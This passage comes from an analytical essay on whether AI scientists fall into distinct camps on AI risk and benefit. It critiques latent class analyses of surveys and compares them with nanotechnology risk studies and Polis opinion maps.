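| Ambiguous | Medium | Medium | 9% | 28.8% |
| Indifferent | Low | Low | 6% | 0.2% |

The sceptics lost more than half their members, the ambiguous class tripled and the indifferent class almost disappeared. Some of this may be due to small differences in what the labels meant or which respondents were included. But if the groups were far apart, a change of method shouldn't move so many people between them.

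The five classes also look like regions of two continuous dimensions, perceived risk and perceived benefit. Scientists' views of the risks explained less than 1% of the variation in their views of the benefits, so the two were almost independent, and a plot of one against the other would probably be a roughly round cloud of points. Dividing that cloud into four corners and a centre would give all five of Bao's classes, without any gaps between them. BIC favoured five classes in Bao's analysis, whereas it favoured no particular number in that of Rafe and colleagues. This shows that five classes fitted better than the other numbers Bao tried, but not that there are gaps between the classes.

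Bao also merged the seven answers into three before forming the classes. "Likely", "very likely" and "certain" became a single answer, so a scientist who rated every risk and benefit "likely" was treated the same as one who rated them all "certain". The average ratings were close to "likely" for both risks and benefits, which probably helps explain why the ambivalent class was so large.

The largest class of AI scientists in Bao's results saw plenty of both benefits and risks, which counts against a simple division between optimists who see only benefits and pessimists who see only risks. The classes also leaned the same way on some policy questions. Both tended to disagree that advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from its unknown risks, with the supportive class averaging 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the sceptical class 1.8. Among the supportive scientists, 71% wanted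 citizens to have a say in regulation, compared with 82% of the sceptical ones. None of the eight items used to form the classes mentioned extinction or loss of control, so the analysis could easily miss a camp that disagreed with everyone else only about those.

Similar analyses of the public's views have given similarly unstable results. An earlier study, *Whose AI?* by Bao, Krause and colleagues, applied latent class analysis to the views of 2,700 US adults on AI's risks and benefits. According to Rafe and colleagues, it found five segments, none clearly positive. Their own analysis, which used mostly questions about risk, found four. The later analysis reported by O'Donovan and colleagues did find a positive class among the public, containing 4.4% of people. The number and type of classes seem to depend a lot on the questions and the method.

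### Disagreement in nanotechnology

Experts on other technologies also disagree about risk. Bao describes a 2016 study by Bertoldo and colleagues, which found that scientists in different disciplines largely agreed about the benefits of nanotechnology but disagreed about its risks. Physicists and chemists thought the benefits clearly outweighed the risks, while toxicologists, life scientists and social scientists thought the two were about equal.

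A scientist's discipline was a useful clue to their opinion of the risks in nanotechnology, but a much poorer one in Bao's survey of AI scientists. Life scientists saw slightly lower risks and slightly lower benefits than computer scientists. But research field and collaboration with other disciplines together added only 0.7% to the explained variation in views of risk, and 0.2% for benefits. Political views and attention to political news explained more, and all of Bao's measures together explained about a tenth of the variation in views of risk. If AI scientists belong to camps, those camps don't seem to be academic disciplines.

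Profession made more difference in Field's survey, where safety researchers differed sharply from the other respondents. This is unsurprising, since many people become safety researchers because they are worried about AI. Toxicologists also study harm, but they probably didn't choose their field out of concern about nanotechnology.

### Looking for a small group

A doomer camp among AI researchers in general could be too small for these methods to find. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written papers related to AI, and they analysed 4,260 responses. They asked respondents what single thing about AI worried them most. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment and control.

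These figures don't measure p(doom), since a researcher could think that AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about tyranny. But 3% of the 3,718 people who answered is roughly 110 people, nearly as many as responded to AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers. Comparing their answers to the other questions with everyone else's would show whether they share a distinct set of views or just one unusual worry. This comparison would also avoid the problem of recruiting worried and unworried people separately, since they all came from the same list of authors.

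Online opinion maps are another way to look for small groups. On Polis, the best-known tool for making them, people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The software places people with similar votes near each other on a two-dimensional map, then uses k-means clustering to divide them into two to five groups. A Polis map of AI safety researchers would therefore show at least two "opinion groups" even if their views formed a perfect continuum.
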